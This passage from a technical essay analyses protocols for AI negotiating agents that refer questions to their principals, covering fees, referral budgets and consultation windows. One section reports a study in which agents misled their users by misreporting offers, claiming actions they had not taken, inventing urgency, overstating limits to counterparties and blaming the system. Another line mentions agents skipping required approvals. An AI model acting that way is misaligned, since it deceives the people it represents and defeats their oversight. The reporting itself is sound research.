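| Between 20 and 40 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Between 40 and 80 | No | No | Yes |
| Above 80 | No | No | No |

A cost of 50 stops the stall, but it also stops half of the honest referrals. Any cost high enough to stop the stall also stops some honest referrals, because some honest referrals are worth less than the stall. A cost of 30 is particularly bad because it discourages only honest agents.

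The charge of 50 may still be worthwhile if stalling is common enough. Let $s$ be the share of would-be referrals that are stalls, and $H$ the harm that each stall does to the two sides taken together. If the agent pays the 50 to its counterparty, the money isn't wasted, and the only loss is the value of the smaller honest referrals that the charge deters, which averages $10(1-s)$ per would-be referral. The gain from preventing stalls is $sH$. With $H = 40$, the charge does more good than harm once stalls make up over 20% of would-be referrals. But a stall mostly moves money from one side to the other, so $H$ may be much smaller. If $H$ is only 5, the threshold rises to 67%.

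If the cost benefits nobody, as when a deal loses value, each of the larger honest referrals also wastes 50. The thresholds then become 47% and 88%. Since nobody has measured how often AI agents stall, a designer can't tell which side of these thresholds a real market is on.

The pump negotiation shows how narrow the range for a fee can be. If the talks would otherwise fail and the manufacturer would have to pay $64,000 elsewhere, a referral that leads it to accept the $62,000 offer is worth $2,000 plus the value of the faster delivery and longer warranty. Stalling to gamble on the supplier's deadline was worth $2,000 on average. To deter stalling but still allow the useful referral, a fee would have to be more than $2,000 but less than $2,000 plus the value of the extras, which the agent itself doesn't know.

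### A case in which a fee works

*Delay in Strategic Information Aggregation* (Damiano, Li and Suen, 2010) describes a situation where a suitable fee does exist. A company's marketing and research managers must agree on how to enter a new market. Marketing favours advertising the existing products, and research favours developing a new one. In some markets one strategy is better for the company, and both managers would prefer it if they knew that, but only the manager who favours it knows it is better. In others the strategies are equally effective, and each manager prefers their own. Each therefore has a reason to claim knowledge they don't have.

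Each manager values the decision they prefer at 100, the other at 0 and a coin toss at 50. A manager without special knowledge assigns probability $\gamma$ to a real conflict, in which the strategies are equally effective. If the managers vote once and toss a coin when they disagree, a manager without special knowledge will vote for the other's strategy when $\gamma$ is below one half. Above one half, both managers vote for their own strategy whatever they know, so the decision is always made by coin toss.

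The rules could require a manager who insists on their own strategy to pay the other a fee. Before the fee, a manager who bluffs gains $50(2\gamma - 1)$ on average by insisting. A manager who knows that their strategy is better would lose 50 by giving way, because the other manager, who is uninformed in that case, would also give way, leading to a coin toss. A fee between these two amounts deters bluffing but not honest claims. The range is 20 to 50 when $\gamma = 0.7$ and 40 to 50 when $\gamma = 0.9$.

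The range never closes completely as long as there is some chance of a common interest, because the manager with real knowledge always has more to gain by insisting. Referrals have no such guarantee, because an agent may honestly need to ask about a minor warranty clause while its rival could make thousands of dollars by stalling.

### Costs paid in time

The cost of a delay depends on how long the agent waits and how much its side loses per hour. In the earlier example, the stall was worth 40 and the honest referral 80. Suppose the stalling agent loses 2 per hour, because its principal has stock in the warehouse and other suppliers to talk to. It needs three hours, so its stall costs 6. The honest agent loses 8 per hour because its factory is idle, and its principal takes nine hours to answer. Its referral costs 72, which leaves a gain of only 8.

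Raising the hourly cost for everyone drives out the honest agent before it stops the stalling one. The honest agent gives up once the cost exceeds 1.11 times the original rate, while stopping the stall takes nearly seven times that rate. At seven times, the stalling agent would pay 42 and the honest one 504. A time cost can separate them only if the honest agent loses a smaller fraction of what it stands to gain than the stalling agent does. Those fractions depend on how busy each principal is and how badly it needs the goods, and have little to do with honesty.

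The stalling agent can also choose when to return. It may come back as soon as the other side concedes, or when another hour no longer seems worth the charge. An honest agent has to wait for an answer, and a careful principal may take longer to give one than a careless one.

In Rubinstein's model, delay favours the more patient side. Kim, Lim and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2024), in *Patience Is Power*, tested this on people by randomly giving them different incentives to be patient. Offers followed each other quickly, but each round of disagreement postponed payment by a week or a month. They conclude that patience is a significant source of bargaining power. If the same is true of AI agents, charging for time would help whichever side finds it easier to wait, even if that side is stalling.

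A delay for real consultation can also mislead the other side. In the signalling models, a long silence means the buyer has little to gain from the deal. A supplier that reasons this way could mistake a purchasing department's slowness for weak interest in pumps and cut its price unnecessarily.

### When costly delay improves decisions

There is also a case for putting a cost on delay. The two managers could solve their problem with a fee, but colleagues often can't pay each other for getting their way. Damiano, Li and Suen have them vote repeatedly until they agree, with both bearing a cost after each round of disagreement. A manager with real knowledge keeps insisting, while one without it becomes less sure that the other is bluffing and so more likely to give way each round. As long as there was some chance of a common interest at the start, the managers find out within a finite number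 of rounds whether one strategy is better for both. They hold out longer when the cost of delay is lower.

Even a tiny cost per round can leave the managers better off on average than an immediate coin toss. If $\gamma$ is one half and the cost per round approaches zero, Damiano and colleagues' formulas give an informed manager an expected score of 69 and an uninformed one 50. Before the managers know which they will be, each can expect 56, against 50 for the coin toss. The benefit is limited to moderate conflict, and by the same formulas it disappears once $\gamma$ passes about 0.56, because the managers then spend too much of the time fighting over markets in which they really do want different things.

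The 2011 paper on deadlines studies a similar conflict in continuous time. When little time remains, the uninformed negotiators stop making concessions and wait for the deadline. If they already suspect that the other side's option is better, they give way at the last moment. Otherwise they hold out, and a coin toss decides. A later deadline only adds delay in the first case, but it can help in the second by leaving more time for concessions. Damiano and colleagues find that, for intermediate levels of conflict, the best deadline is the shortest one that still lets the better option win.

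A severe threat may not be the best way to get this benefit. The workshop slides *Optimal Delay in Committees* (Damiano, Li and Suen, 2018) explain that threatening a long enough delay would make people give up self-interested disagreement without ever suffering the delay. But one person's mistake could then hurt everyone, and the group would be tempted to waive the delay when the time came. For groups that can credibly impose only a limited delay, *Optimal delay in committees* (Damiano, Li and Suen, 2021) finds that the best scheme doesn't impose the maximum after every disagreement.

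These results depend on several conditions that may not hold when an agent consults its principal. The negotiators must have partly common interests. This may be true of delivery and warranty, where the manufacturer and the supplier could both prefer the same package if they pooled what they know. It isn't true of price alone, and the 2011 paper describes long negotiations in such a pure conflict as wasteful. The models also rule out side payments, but the parties to a purchase can compensate each other through the price. Finally, the models charge both sides for delay, so they don't directly support a fee that only the referring agent pays.

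Software makes it easier to commit to a delay because it can reject messages until an agreed period, such as a week, is over. Without that restriction, people can agree to wait a week and then decide to meet again an hour later. The two principals could still reopen the talks somewhere else.

The condition that fits referrals worst is that the negotiators in these models already have all the information they will ever get, and delay makes them act on it more honestly. The buyer's agent, by contrast, pauses to find out whether a 24-month warranty is worth $2,000 to the manufacturer. Damiano and colleagues mention earlier work by Christopher Avery and Peter Zemsky, who argued that the chance to wait for new information before answering an offer is valuable in itself. A charge on delay may stop an agent that already knows enough from holding out, but it also makes it more expensive for an agent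 to learn what its principal wants.

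## Referral budgets

A referral budget limits how often a side may pause for a referral, but doesn't charge for the time taken. An agent pays nothing for referrals within its allowance and can't buy more. The rule is easy to enforce because the protocol only has to count announcements. It is also crude, because it counts a question worth thousands of dollars the same as an empty excuse.

### Writing the rule

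If both sides draw referrals from a shared pool, either can use up the other's chances to consult. With a pool of two, the supplier's agent could announce two empty referrals and leave the buyer's agent with none. Each side therefore needs its own allowance. Equal allowances can still burden one side more, because an agent with authority to accept anything up to its reservation value rarely has to ask, while the pump buyer's agent has to ask about every price between $60,000 and $64,000.

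A designer could also set a separate allowance for each issue, such as one referral on price, one on delivery and one on warranty. But the supplier's $62,000 offer changes all three at once, so the designer would have to specify which allowance a question about the package uses. If agents can add issues during the talks, each new issue adds another referral. A single allowance for the whole negotiation avoids both problems.

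A referral budget has to count pauses because the protocol can't detect an agent's questions to its principal. An agent that consults its principal while it keeps bargaining causes no delay and has no pause to announce. Agents in ANAC's 2020 league worked this way, running one thread for questions and another for offers in parallel. According to *Baseline Strategies for the ANAC Automated Negotiation League*, they started with only a partial ranking of the possible deals and could question the user during the negotiation, for a penalty. A budget would not have affected them. It mainly affects agents that can't make another offer until they have an answer.

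The other side can also try to exhaust the budget. If the buyer's agent has one referral, the supplier's agent can open with a complicated package that forces the buyer's agent to use it, and keep its real offer for later. The protocol could prevent this by restoring a referral whenever the other side adds an issue or discloses a new fact, such as the end of the pump's production. Even without this rule, the tactic may not help the supplier, because a buyer's agent with no referrals left can't agree to $61,000.

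An agent that has used up its referrals can make only the three moves of the ordinary alternating-offers protocol, which in effect has a referral budget of zero.

### One referral for two questions

Suppose an agent may make only one referral during a negotiation, and two questions come up in turn. Referring each question is worth between 0 and 100 to the agent's side, with every value equally likely. The agent learns the value of referring a question when it comes up, and must decide whether to refer the first before seeing the second.

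If the agent saves its referral, it can use it on the second question, which is worth 50 on average. It should therefore refer the first question only if that is worth more than 50. This happens half the time, and the first question is then worth 75 on average. The expected value is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 75 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 50 = 62.5.$$

Without a cap, the agent would refer both questions, for an expected total of 100, so the cap lowers an honest agent's expected total by 37.5. Most of that loss is unavoidable with a single referral, because even an agent that knew both values in advance and picked the larger would expect only 66.7.

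Now suppose that a stalling agent would use both occasions to stall, and that blocking one stall saves the counterparty 50. If a share $s$ of agents are stallers, the cap does more good than harm when

$$50s > 37.5(1 - s), \qquad \text{or} \qquad s > 0.43.$$

For the cap to be worthwhile, stallers would have to make up more than about 43% of agents, ignoring the delay that honest referrals cause. The cap also spares the counterparty one honest referral, and if the delay from that referral would have reduced its payoff by 10, the threshold falls to 35%.

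A larger budget helps honest agents a good deal. The table shows the share of its questions' total value that an honest agent can expect to keep if it knows how many questions will arise and rations its referrals optimally.

| Questions that arise | Budget of 1 | Budget of 2 | Budget of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 46% | 80% | 100% |
| 4 | 37% | 66% | 87% |
| 5 | 31% | 56% | 76% |

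With four questions, a second referral adds 29 percentage points and a third adds 21, but each referral also gives a stalling agent another chance to delay.

### What a question is worth

These calculations assume that the agent can tell how much a referral is worth before making it. Research on preference elicitation, or how software learns what its user wants, offers ways to estimate this. In this research, each question takes some of the user's time and causes some annoyance, and the agent has to decide whether the answer is worth it.

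In *The Value of Information in Automated Negotiation* (Baarslag and Kaisers, 2017), an agent asks the user a question if the expected gain from the answer is greater than the cost of asking. To calculate that gain, the agent finds its best plan for each answer the user might give, averages what those plans would earn, and subtracts what its best plan would earn without asking.

In the pump negotiation, the supplier's $62,000 offer scored 0.495 under one set of the manufacturer's possible weights, and the authorised deal at $60,000 scored 0.24. Under the other set, the scores were 0.275 and 0.36. If the agent thinks both sets are equally likely, the supplier would agree to either deal, and the agent is free to choose without asking, it would take the $62,000 offer, which averages 0.385. If it asked first, it would get the better deal each time and average 0.4275, so the answer is worth 0.0425.

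But without a referral, the agent can't accept $62,000 and has to settle for the authorised deal, which averages 0.30. The referral is therefore worth 0.1275. Two thirds of that value comes from getting permission and one third from learning what the manufacturer prefers.

A question is worth nothing if no answer would change what the agent does, even if the agent is very unsure. Baarslag and Kaisers tested their rule on three scenarios from the 2012 ANAC competition, with 258 yes-or-no questions available. It did significantly better than asking nothing as long as asking each question reduced the agent's utility by less than 6% of the highest utility it could reach. It also beat a method that chose questions to reduce the agent's uncertainty as fast as possible. The simulated opponent was very simple and only accepted or rejected offers.

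Their rule considers one question at a time. Baarslag and Gerding (2015), in *Optimal Incremental Preference Elicitation during Negotiation*, work out the best sequence of questions in a stricter model, where an agent may propose or accept a deal only after the user has told it what that deal is worth. For each possible deal the agent calculates an index $z$ that satisfies

$$\int_z^{\infty} (x - z)\,dF(x) = c.$$

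Here $c$ is the cost of asking about the deal, and $F$ is the probability distribution of the deal's value, allowing for the chance that the opponent refuses it. The agent asks about the deal with the highest index first and stops when it has an option worth more than every remaining index. The rule comes from Martin Weitzman's 1979 solution to a problem about boxes that hold unknown prizes and cost something to open.

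In the paper's example, an agent is buying software for Alice near the end of a negotiation. Ending without a deal is worth 0.2 to her, and each question subtracts 0.2 from the value of the outcome. The supplier has made two offers, one worth anything from 0 to 1 and the other between 0.4 and 0.6. A third deal would be worth between 0.8 and 0.9, but the supplier has only a 50% chance of accepting it. The three deals have indices of 0.37, 0.30 and 0.325, so the agent should ask about the first offer and accept it if it turns out to be worth more than 0.325. Otherwise it should ask about the third deal and propose it. On average, the agent asks 1.3 questions and achieves a value of 0.353 after subtracting 0.2 for each question.

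If each question needs its own referral, a budget of one changes which question the agent should ask first. Asking only about the risky offer would earn 0.320 on average, while asking only about the third deal would earn 0.325, so the agent should now ask about the third deal. Asking about the risky offer first was better only because the agent could ask again if the answer was disappointing. The difference is small here, but a cap can change which questions an agent asks as well as how many.

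In 200 randomly generated scenarios, the index rule earned more than the four simpler ways of choosing questions when each question cost between 0.1 and 0.7. Once a question cost about 0.65, the best course was to ask nothing and break off the talks, because the agent couldn't accept a deal it hadn't asked about. An agent with a very narrow mandate would be in much the same position after using up its referrals.

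In both models, each question burdens the user. An agent that only pretends to consult bothers nobody, so the user's annoyance discourages only honest referrals. To separate honest referrals from false ones, a penalty would have to discourage only the false ones.

### How agents adapt to a cap

An honest agent with a limited budget saves referrals for later questions that may be worth more. In the two-question example, it doesn't refer a first question worth 40, although the answer would be useful. In one negotiation out of eight, it skips the first question and then uses the referral on one worth less. With one referral for five questions, it would refer the first only if that question was worth more than 74. An agent that expects more questions than arise will save too many referrals and may finish with some unused.

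The agent can also hold a question until others arise and refer them together. Suppose the first question loses half its value by the time the second arises. Waiting then gives half the first question's value plus an average of 50 for the second, while asking immediately gives the first question's full value and nothing for the second. Since no question is worth more than 100, waiting is never worse, and it raises the expected value from 62.5 to 75. If questions kept their full value, an honest agent would lose nothing under the cap. In practice, a later counter-offer may already have overridden the offer that the first question concerns.

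Another way to save referrals is to ask broader questions. On Monday the buyer's agent could ask the manufacturer how high the price can go and how much each day of earlier delivery and each extra month of warranty is worth, rather than only whether it may accept $62,000 on the terms offered. It could then also deal with Tuesday's offer of $61,000 without asking again. But the manufacturer has to answer questions about offers that may never arrive, and the agent learns more about the manufacturer's limits, which it might disclose to the supplier.

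An agent's last referral has no later use, so even an honest agent may spend it on something trivial. A stalling agent will try to use it when delay gains it the most, which is near the deadline if the opponent is Boulware (concedes late). Suppose a stalling agent could gain 10 from an early stall and 40 from a late one, at the counterparty's expense. If it has only one referral, it gives up the early stall and keeps the late one. The cap then saves the counterparty only 10, and stallers would have to make up 79% of agents before the cap did more good than harm, compared with 43% when a blocked stall saved 50.

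A designer could ban referrals in the last few rounds. But principals often want to see the final terms before a deal binds them, so the ban would also block some of the most valuable honest referrals. Exempting final approval from the budget would protect those referrals, but it would also let a stalling agent pause at the end without using any of its budget.

The most worrying response is for an agent to decide alone on something outside its mandate. With no referrals left on Tuesday, the buyer's agent might guess, perhaps correctly, that the manufacturer would agree to $61,000 for delivery in ten days, and accept. Some models in Liu's benchmark skipped required approvals even though asking took only one turn. No one has tested whether a cap makes this more common, but agents would have to give up more to follow their mandates.

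### Budgets over many decisions

A theoretical result supports budgets, but it applies to large numbers of decisions. Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, consider a group decision in which each person's preferences are private and people may gain by misstating them. They link many independent copies of the decision and give each person a budget of claims. Across all the copies, a person must report each preference as often as people are known to hold it.

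Suppose people feel strongly about half of all decisions. Each person may then claim strong feelings in exactly half of them. Someone who exaggerates about a minor matter uses up a claim they will want for an important one, so they do best by being as truthful as the budget allows. Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that losses from private information become negligible as the number of decisions grows. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022) later found, in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, that one of the 2007 paper's bounds on untruthful reports was too tight. The theorem holds with a looser bound, and the proportion of lies still shrinks towards zero.

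The number of copies matters because an exact quota forces even honest people to misreport. Someone with strong feelings about both of two decisions can claim them only once, and someone with strong feelings about neither has to claim them anyway. If each decision is equally likely to matter or not, the average share of forced misreports is:

| Number of decisions | Forced misreports |
|---|---|
| 2 | 25% |
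| 10 | 12% |
| 100 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 1.3% |

A single negotiation with two or three questions is far too short for this to work well. It also fails the other conditions. The questions aren't independent, because they all depend on the same manufacturer's needs and finances. The designer would have to know how often honest agents need to consult, and there are no data on that. The questions arrive one at a time, whereas in the two-party bargaining version of the result, which *A note on linked bargaining* improves on, the players learn their values and trade on many identical copies of the bargaining problem at once.

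A platform where the same company makes hundreds of similar purchases comes closer to these conditions. Suppose an honest company has a one-in-five chance of needing a referral in each purchase, independent of the others. It would need more than 28 referrals in 100 purchases only about 2% of the time, so the platform could allow 28 per 100 and almost never restrict an honest company. A company that wanted to stall every time could then do so in at most 28 purchases, whereas a budget of one referral per negotiation would let it stall in all 100. It would still choose the 28 purchases where stalling helped it most, and the platform would have to stop it from opening a new account when the allowance ran out.

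### What consultation does to language-model agents

No study seems to have tested a protocol-level cap on referrals with language models. The closest evidence comes from *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), which measured what happens when an agent can consult its user. The study covered 11,200 negotiations with eight models and seven games, most of them about a price or the division of a fixed amount. In half of the runs, each agent had its user's preferences in its instructions and bargained alone. In the other half, one side's agent started without those preferences and had to learn them from a user played by GPT-5.6 Terra. This user talked to the agent before the first offer, answered questions during the negotiation and had to approve any final deal.

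Pan and colleagues also tried two less active users. The passive one handed over its private information at the start and then answered every question with "I'll leave it to you". The other gave real guidance at the start and then became passive.

| User | Change in payout | Misconduct towards the user | Misconduct towards the counterparty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 2.6% of agents |
| Passive throughout | −0.3% | 8.6% | 3.7% |
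| Active only at the start | +7.0% | 8.8% | 4.1% |
| Active throughout | +13.7% | 14.3% | 5.5% |

A conversation before the talks begin delays nobody, so a referral budget need not count it. In this experiment, that conversation alone produced about half of the gain in payout. On a smaller set of models and games, it produced more than three quarters of the gain (18.6% out of 24.0%). If these results carry over to real principals, agents under a cap would lose only part of the benefit of consulting, provided they got good guidance at the outset.

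The gain seems to have come from the user's advice about how to bargain, not from learning the user's preferences. On the smaller set, agents that already had the preferences in their instructions gained just as much from a live user, 24.2%. In one published transcript, the user tells the agent what to ask for first and what to concede. The study may therefore offer little evidence about the value of facts and permission, which are the main reasons for a referral in the pump negotiation.

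The gains were largest in a simple sale (35.8%) and in the division of $100 (25.9%), where one side's extra dollar comes from the other. In all five games with a significant gain, payouts depended only on money. Having a user made no significant difference in the two games where both sides could benefit by trading items they valued differently. Fewer consultations might therefore have cost the consulting side money without making the two sides together much worse off.

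Agents with an active user bargained harder. They made 5.0 offers on average, compared with 2.9 for agents on their own, and usually conceded less each time. They also presented a flexible preference as a fixed limit in 17.35% of runs, compared with 2.92% for agents on their own. One user described its target as "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but its agent told the counterparty that the target was non-negotiable. A supplier therefore has reason to doubt an agent that says "my principal won't go higher" after a referral, even if the agent did consult its principal.

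When the user was active, 14.3% of agents misled or improperly pressured them at least once. These agents misreported offers, claimed to have done things they hadn't, or invented a need to hurry. The rate ranged from 1.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 50.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These figures depend on the judgments of another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, though it agreed well with one author's labels on a sample of 20 negotiations. Misconduct had almost no correlation with payout, so it doesn't look like a successful tactic.

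A cap on questions might not reduce misconduct much, because agents with a passive user still misbehaved in 8.6% of runs. Removing the final consent step had a larger effect, cutting misconduct towards the user from 13.4% to 4.3% on the smaller set of models and games, with little change in payout. Pan and colleagues point out that the agent reports the deal to its user at this step, so removing it takes away an occasion to misreport. It also takes away the user's last chance to notice misconduct.

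This evidence bears only indirectly on referral budgets. Consulting did not use up a turn. A transcript in the appendix shows an agent asking its user about an offer and accepting it within the same turn, and the software allowed one consultation per turn. The counterparty couldn't see these conversations and lost nothing while they took place, so stalling was impossible. The agents' instructions mention a budget of messages to the user, under which agents can no longer ask once only two messages remain. But the paper doesn't give its size, and no experiment varied it.

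A limit on referrals may lead an agent to skip one it needs, as happened in one transcript. Two agents were dividing books, hats and a ball. One was offered both hats but told its user that the offer was both hats and the ball, and the user approved. In its private reasoning, the agent then noticed the mistake and considered asking the user again, but noted that this "would consume budget" and accepted the offer instead. At the consent step it blamed the system for the discrepancy, but the user could see the exact terms and refused. If final approval counts against the budget, an agent with no referrals left can't give its principal the chance to check the terms and refuse.

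## Fixed consultation windows

Under a referral budget, a single pause could still last a week. A consultation window fixes the time allowed for each referral. Together, the two rules cap the delay from referrals, so an agent with two four-hour referrals can use them to hold up the talks for at most eight hours. A designer has to decide when the clock starts, what it counts, whether anyone can extend it, and what happens when it runs out.

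### Setting the clock

Between two organisations, the clock has to start when the buyer's agent announces the referral, because the supplier can't observe when the principal receives the question. The agent could announce a referral at ten and not pass the question on until noon. The time it takes to reach the principal therefore counts against the window, even though the principal can't answer before the question arrives.

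A four-hour consultation window that opens at 4:00 p.m. on a Friday closes at 8:00 p.m., after the purchasing department has gone home. If only office hours count, from 9:00 a.m. to 5:00 p.m., the window closes at noon on Monday. That is fair to the manufacturer, but it lets a stalling agent gain a 68-hour delay by waiting until Friday afternoon to start the window.

Measuring a consultation window in turns instead of hours doesn't work well because the supplier's agent would control how long it lasts. The agent could use up a three-turn window in a second by sending three messages, or keep it open for days by sending none.

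If the protocol also has an overall deadline, the designer must decide whether to pause that clock during a referral. Pausing it removes one reason to stall, because a supplier's agent that lowers its price as the deadline approaches would then ask the same price at the end of the window as at the start. The buyer may still have reason to stall if the supplier faces a deadline the protocol can't pause, such as the end of its quarter.

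If the referring agent can extend the window itself, a stalling agent will always do so, and the rule only makes the window longer. The protocol could instead let the counterparty grant extensions. The counterparty would agree whenever it preferred a late answer to none, as it often does when the current offer suits it.

### Who gains from silence

With a four-hour window, Monday's referral would expire at two o'clock, two hours before the manufacturer's answer. Who benefits from those two hours depends on what happens by default when the window expires.

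If silence counts as acceptance, the manufacturer has bought the pumps at a price its agent had no authority to accept. The supplier therefore has a reason to send such offers when the manufacturer is least likely to reply, such as the evening before a public holiday. A stalling agent can use this default too. If its principal would be content with $62,000, the agent can spend the four hours looking for a better price and, if it finds none, accept the offer by staying silent.

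If silence counts as rejection, the offer lapses at two and the buyer's agent must make a counter-offer or leave. An honest agent may lose a deal that its principal wanted, while a stalling agent has gained four hours and loses an offer it may never have meant to accept. Even an agent whose principal refused at 10:05 can stay silent until two, because a refusal and an expired window have the same result. To change that, expiry would have to be worse for the buyer than an honest "no", perhaps because its agent would lose the next referral. But then the manufacturer's agent would also lose a referral whenever the purchasing manager was stuck in a meeting.

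A protocol can also suspend the talks when the window closes and leave everything as it is until someone acts. The window then doesn't limit the delay, and the side that can wait more easily gains from every further hour. Suspension deters an agent from stalling only if it also releases the supplier from its offer, because an open offer is valuable to the side that can accept it.

The fourth possibility is to pass the question to another person with authority and open a new window. This helps when the first person is ill or travelling, though the deputy may know less about the purchase. It also doubles the time available to an agent that is stalling.

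### The Human Escalation Mechanism draft

*The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) specifies a consultation window in detail. HEM covers an agent and the people responsible for it, usually inside one organisation. It has no counterparty, but like a negotiation protocol it needs rules for timing and for what happens when nobody replies.

When an agent needs a human decision, a supervising program sends the request to the first person on an ordered list. The agent can't skip this step or falsely claim to have asked, because the program sends the request itself and logs each message and reply. Each person must have at least 60 seconds to reply, starting when the program delivers the request or tries to. If delivery fails, the program moves to the next person immediately.

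The organisation has to choose in advance what happens if a person doesn't answer. The program can pass the request on, suspend the agent's session, end it, or approve the action itself. Sato lets the program approve an action only after checking it against the organisation's policy, and never when the action is high-value. If nobody on the list answers, the program suspends the session unless the organisation has chosen to end it. Declaring the default in advance would matter even more between two companies, since a side that could choose after the window closed would pick whatever suited it.

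A person who can't decide yet may defer once, for no longer than the original window. With three people on the list and four hours for each, the requests could take 24 hours instead of 12. The person digitally signs each deferral, so a stalling agent could not invent one, though a principal who wanted to stall could still sign one.

While a request is pending, the program rejects every action that would change the matter under review, although the agent can still read records and plan. In the pump negotiation, this could stop the buyer's agent from accepting an offer of $59,000 that arrived at noon, even though its mandate covers that price. An answer that arrives after the request has closed has no effect. The draft's security section also requires rate limits on escalations, because anyone who can trigger an escalation can delay the work.

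Sato illustrates approval fatigue with a procurement agent that sends 47 requests in 90 minutes. The person approving them spends 45 seconds on each at first, but ends up spending less than three. The program then blocks further approvals for 30 minutes. A 20-minute consultation window set by a counterparty would expire during that break.

The most useful part of HEM for the supplier would be its record of who decided what and when, which could show whether the manufacturer had answered at 10:05 or at four. But Sato leaves open how one organisation would receive and verify evidence of a decision made in another.

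HEM is an Internet-Draft by one author, Sato, and is not a standard. The IETF's page for the June version lists it as an individual submission with no publication stream. The September version expires in March 2027. The text is still changing. Version 05 omitted the section on timeouts, and version 06 restored it.

### How long a window should last

Suppose principals take eight hours to reply on average, and their reply times follow an exponential distribution. (People haggling for themselves on eBay, where offers lapsed after 48 hours, took about six.) The share of honest referrals still unanswered after $T$ hours is then

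$$e^{-T/8}.$$

A 24-hour window cuts off 5% of honest referrals and an 8-hour window cuts off 37%. A stalling agent uses the whole window in either case.

Now suppose that 10% of principals are away for three days and take the usual time to reply once they return.

| Window, and a stalling agent's delay | Honest referrals cut off, everyone available | Honest referrals cut off, 10% away |
|---|---|---|
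| 4 hours | 61% | 65% |
| 8 hours | 37% | 43% |
| 24 hours | 5% | 14% |
| 48 hours | 0.2% | 10% |
| 72 hours | 0.01% | 10% |
| 96 hours | Almost none | 0.5% |

Lengthening the window from one day to three does little for honest agents, because most principals who haven't answered after a day are away. The window would have to last about 78 hours, more than three times as long as before, to bring the share of honest agents cut off back to 5%.

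Passing the question to a deputy after 24 hours works better than giving one person 48 hours to answer. If the deputy is just as likely to be away as the first person, both windows expire in only 2% of honest referrals, compared with 10% for a single 48-hour window. A stalling agent gets 48 hours under either rule. The advantage shrinks if both people tend to be away at the same time, such as over a public holiday.

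The best length also depends on how common stalling is. Let an honest answer be worth 80 if it arrives in time and nothing if it arrives late, and let each hour of waiting cost the two sides 1 between them. If a share $s$ of referrals are stalls, the window should close when the value of the honest answers expected in the next hour no longer covers the cost of waiting for everyone who is still silent. With all principals available, this happens when

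$$80\,(1-s)\,\tfrac{1}{8}\,e^{-T/8} = s + (1-s)\,e^{-T/8}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad T = 8 \ln\frac{9(1-s)}{s}.$$

The best window is about 41 hours if 5% of referrals are stalls, 29 hours if 20% are, and 18 hours if half are. At 90% it falls to zero, so the protocol should not allow referrals. A designer can therefore misjudge the share by a lot and still choose a tolerable window. If the share is 20% but the designer assumes 5%, the 41-hour window cuts off less than 1% of honest agents' referrals, and each stall lasts 12 hours longer than it would under the best window.

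When 10% of principals are away and 20% of referrals are stalls, the best window shortens slightly to 25 hours. After a day, most of the honest agents still waiting have an absent principal, so another hour is unlikely to bring an answer. Waiting for absent principals to return would lose more than their answers are worth.

The supplier can apply the same reasoning to a single agent's silence. If one referral in five is a stall and all principals are available, there is an 83% chance that an agent that hasn't replied after 24 hours is stalling. If 10% of principals are away, the chance falls to 63%. A supplier that ignores absences will accuse too many honest agents.

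These calculations are based on reply times that do not depend on the length of the window. But deadlines can change how agents and people behave, and there is some evidence on both.

### Agents that lose track of time

An answer that arrives within the window helps only if the agent acts on it before the window closes. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) tested how well language models negotiate under real-time deadlines. Each deadline covered a whole negotiation and nobody consulted a principal, so the study offers only indirect evidence about consultation windows.

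Sehgal and colleagues had two copies of GPT-5.1-chat-latest, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, negotiate a job offer covering seven issues, including salary, start date and location. Each pair had four, five or six minutes, and each message used up the time it would take to speak it at 150 words per minute. Half of the pairs saw the time limit only once, at the start. The other half also saw the seconds left with every message. There were 300 negotiations of each kind.

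Agents given only the time limit closed 4% of deals, and agents with the countdown closed 32%. With a limit of five to nine messages instead of a time limit, the same model closed 98% to 100%. So the agents could reach deals but often failed to do so before time ran out.

The countdown barely changed the offers. In both groups, first offers were worth about 20,100 points to the two sides combined. But with the countdown, the odds of acceptance were more than six times as high for an offer of the same value under the same deadline.

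An exact time may not be necessary. When every message included a short reminder, with no number, that the deadline was near and the agent should act with urgency, agents closed more deals than with the countdown. Such a reminder would be risky during a referral, because an agent told to hurry from the first minute might accept a poor offer before its principal has answered.

In May 2026 Sehgal and colleagues tried two further cues with three models. One repeated the original time limit in every message, and the other told the agents to work out the elapsed and remaining time before each move. Each row below compares a cue with runs made in the same batch.

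| Model | Cue | Limit given once | With the cue | With a countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | Limit repeated | 2.3% | 6.7% | 23.0% |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | Told to track time | 1.7% | 35.7% | 23.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | Limit repeated | 40.0% | 47.3% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Told to track time | 43.3% | 55.7% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | Limit repeated | 19.0% | 16.3% | 28.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | Told to track time | 16.3% | 14.3% | 35.3% |

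Repeating the limit helped little. Telling the agents to track time worked better than a countdown for one model and made no useful difference for another. GPT-5-mini did especially badly with the instruction to track time when messages no longer used up speaking time. It closed 60% of deals in six minutes, compared with 95% for agents that were told the limit once and given no further help.

The original experiment covered ten model configurations, and the countdown made a statistically significant difference in five. GPT-4.1 did best, closing 45% of negotiations without the countdown and 72% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 closed almost none in either case, so we can learn little about its sense of time from its results. Qwen3-8B closed about 32% either way with reasoning off. With reasoning on, it spent so long thinking that it averaged about two messages per negotiation and closed at most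 3%. GPT-5 had a similar problem.

A second negotiation, about hiring an animator, was so hard that GPT-5.1-chat-latest closed no more than 5% of deals even with the countdown. The effect also depends on how tight the limit is. Without speaking time, the countdown raised the share of deals closed within 30 seconds from 1% to 84%, but with two minutes or more, nearly every pair reached a deal even without the countdown. All the models date from 2025, and newer ones may track time better. Sehgal and colleagues had no human comparison group, so it is unclear whether people told the limit only once would do better.

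An easy precaution would be to state the time left in the consultation window in every protocol message. But few messages arrive during a referral, and a language model does nothing until software calls it, so the agent's own software would also have to call the model shortly before the window closes. HEM has a similar reminder for people. After a deferral, the program should notify the person again when 20% of the extended time is left.

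### People who decide near a deadline

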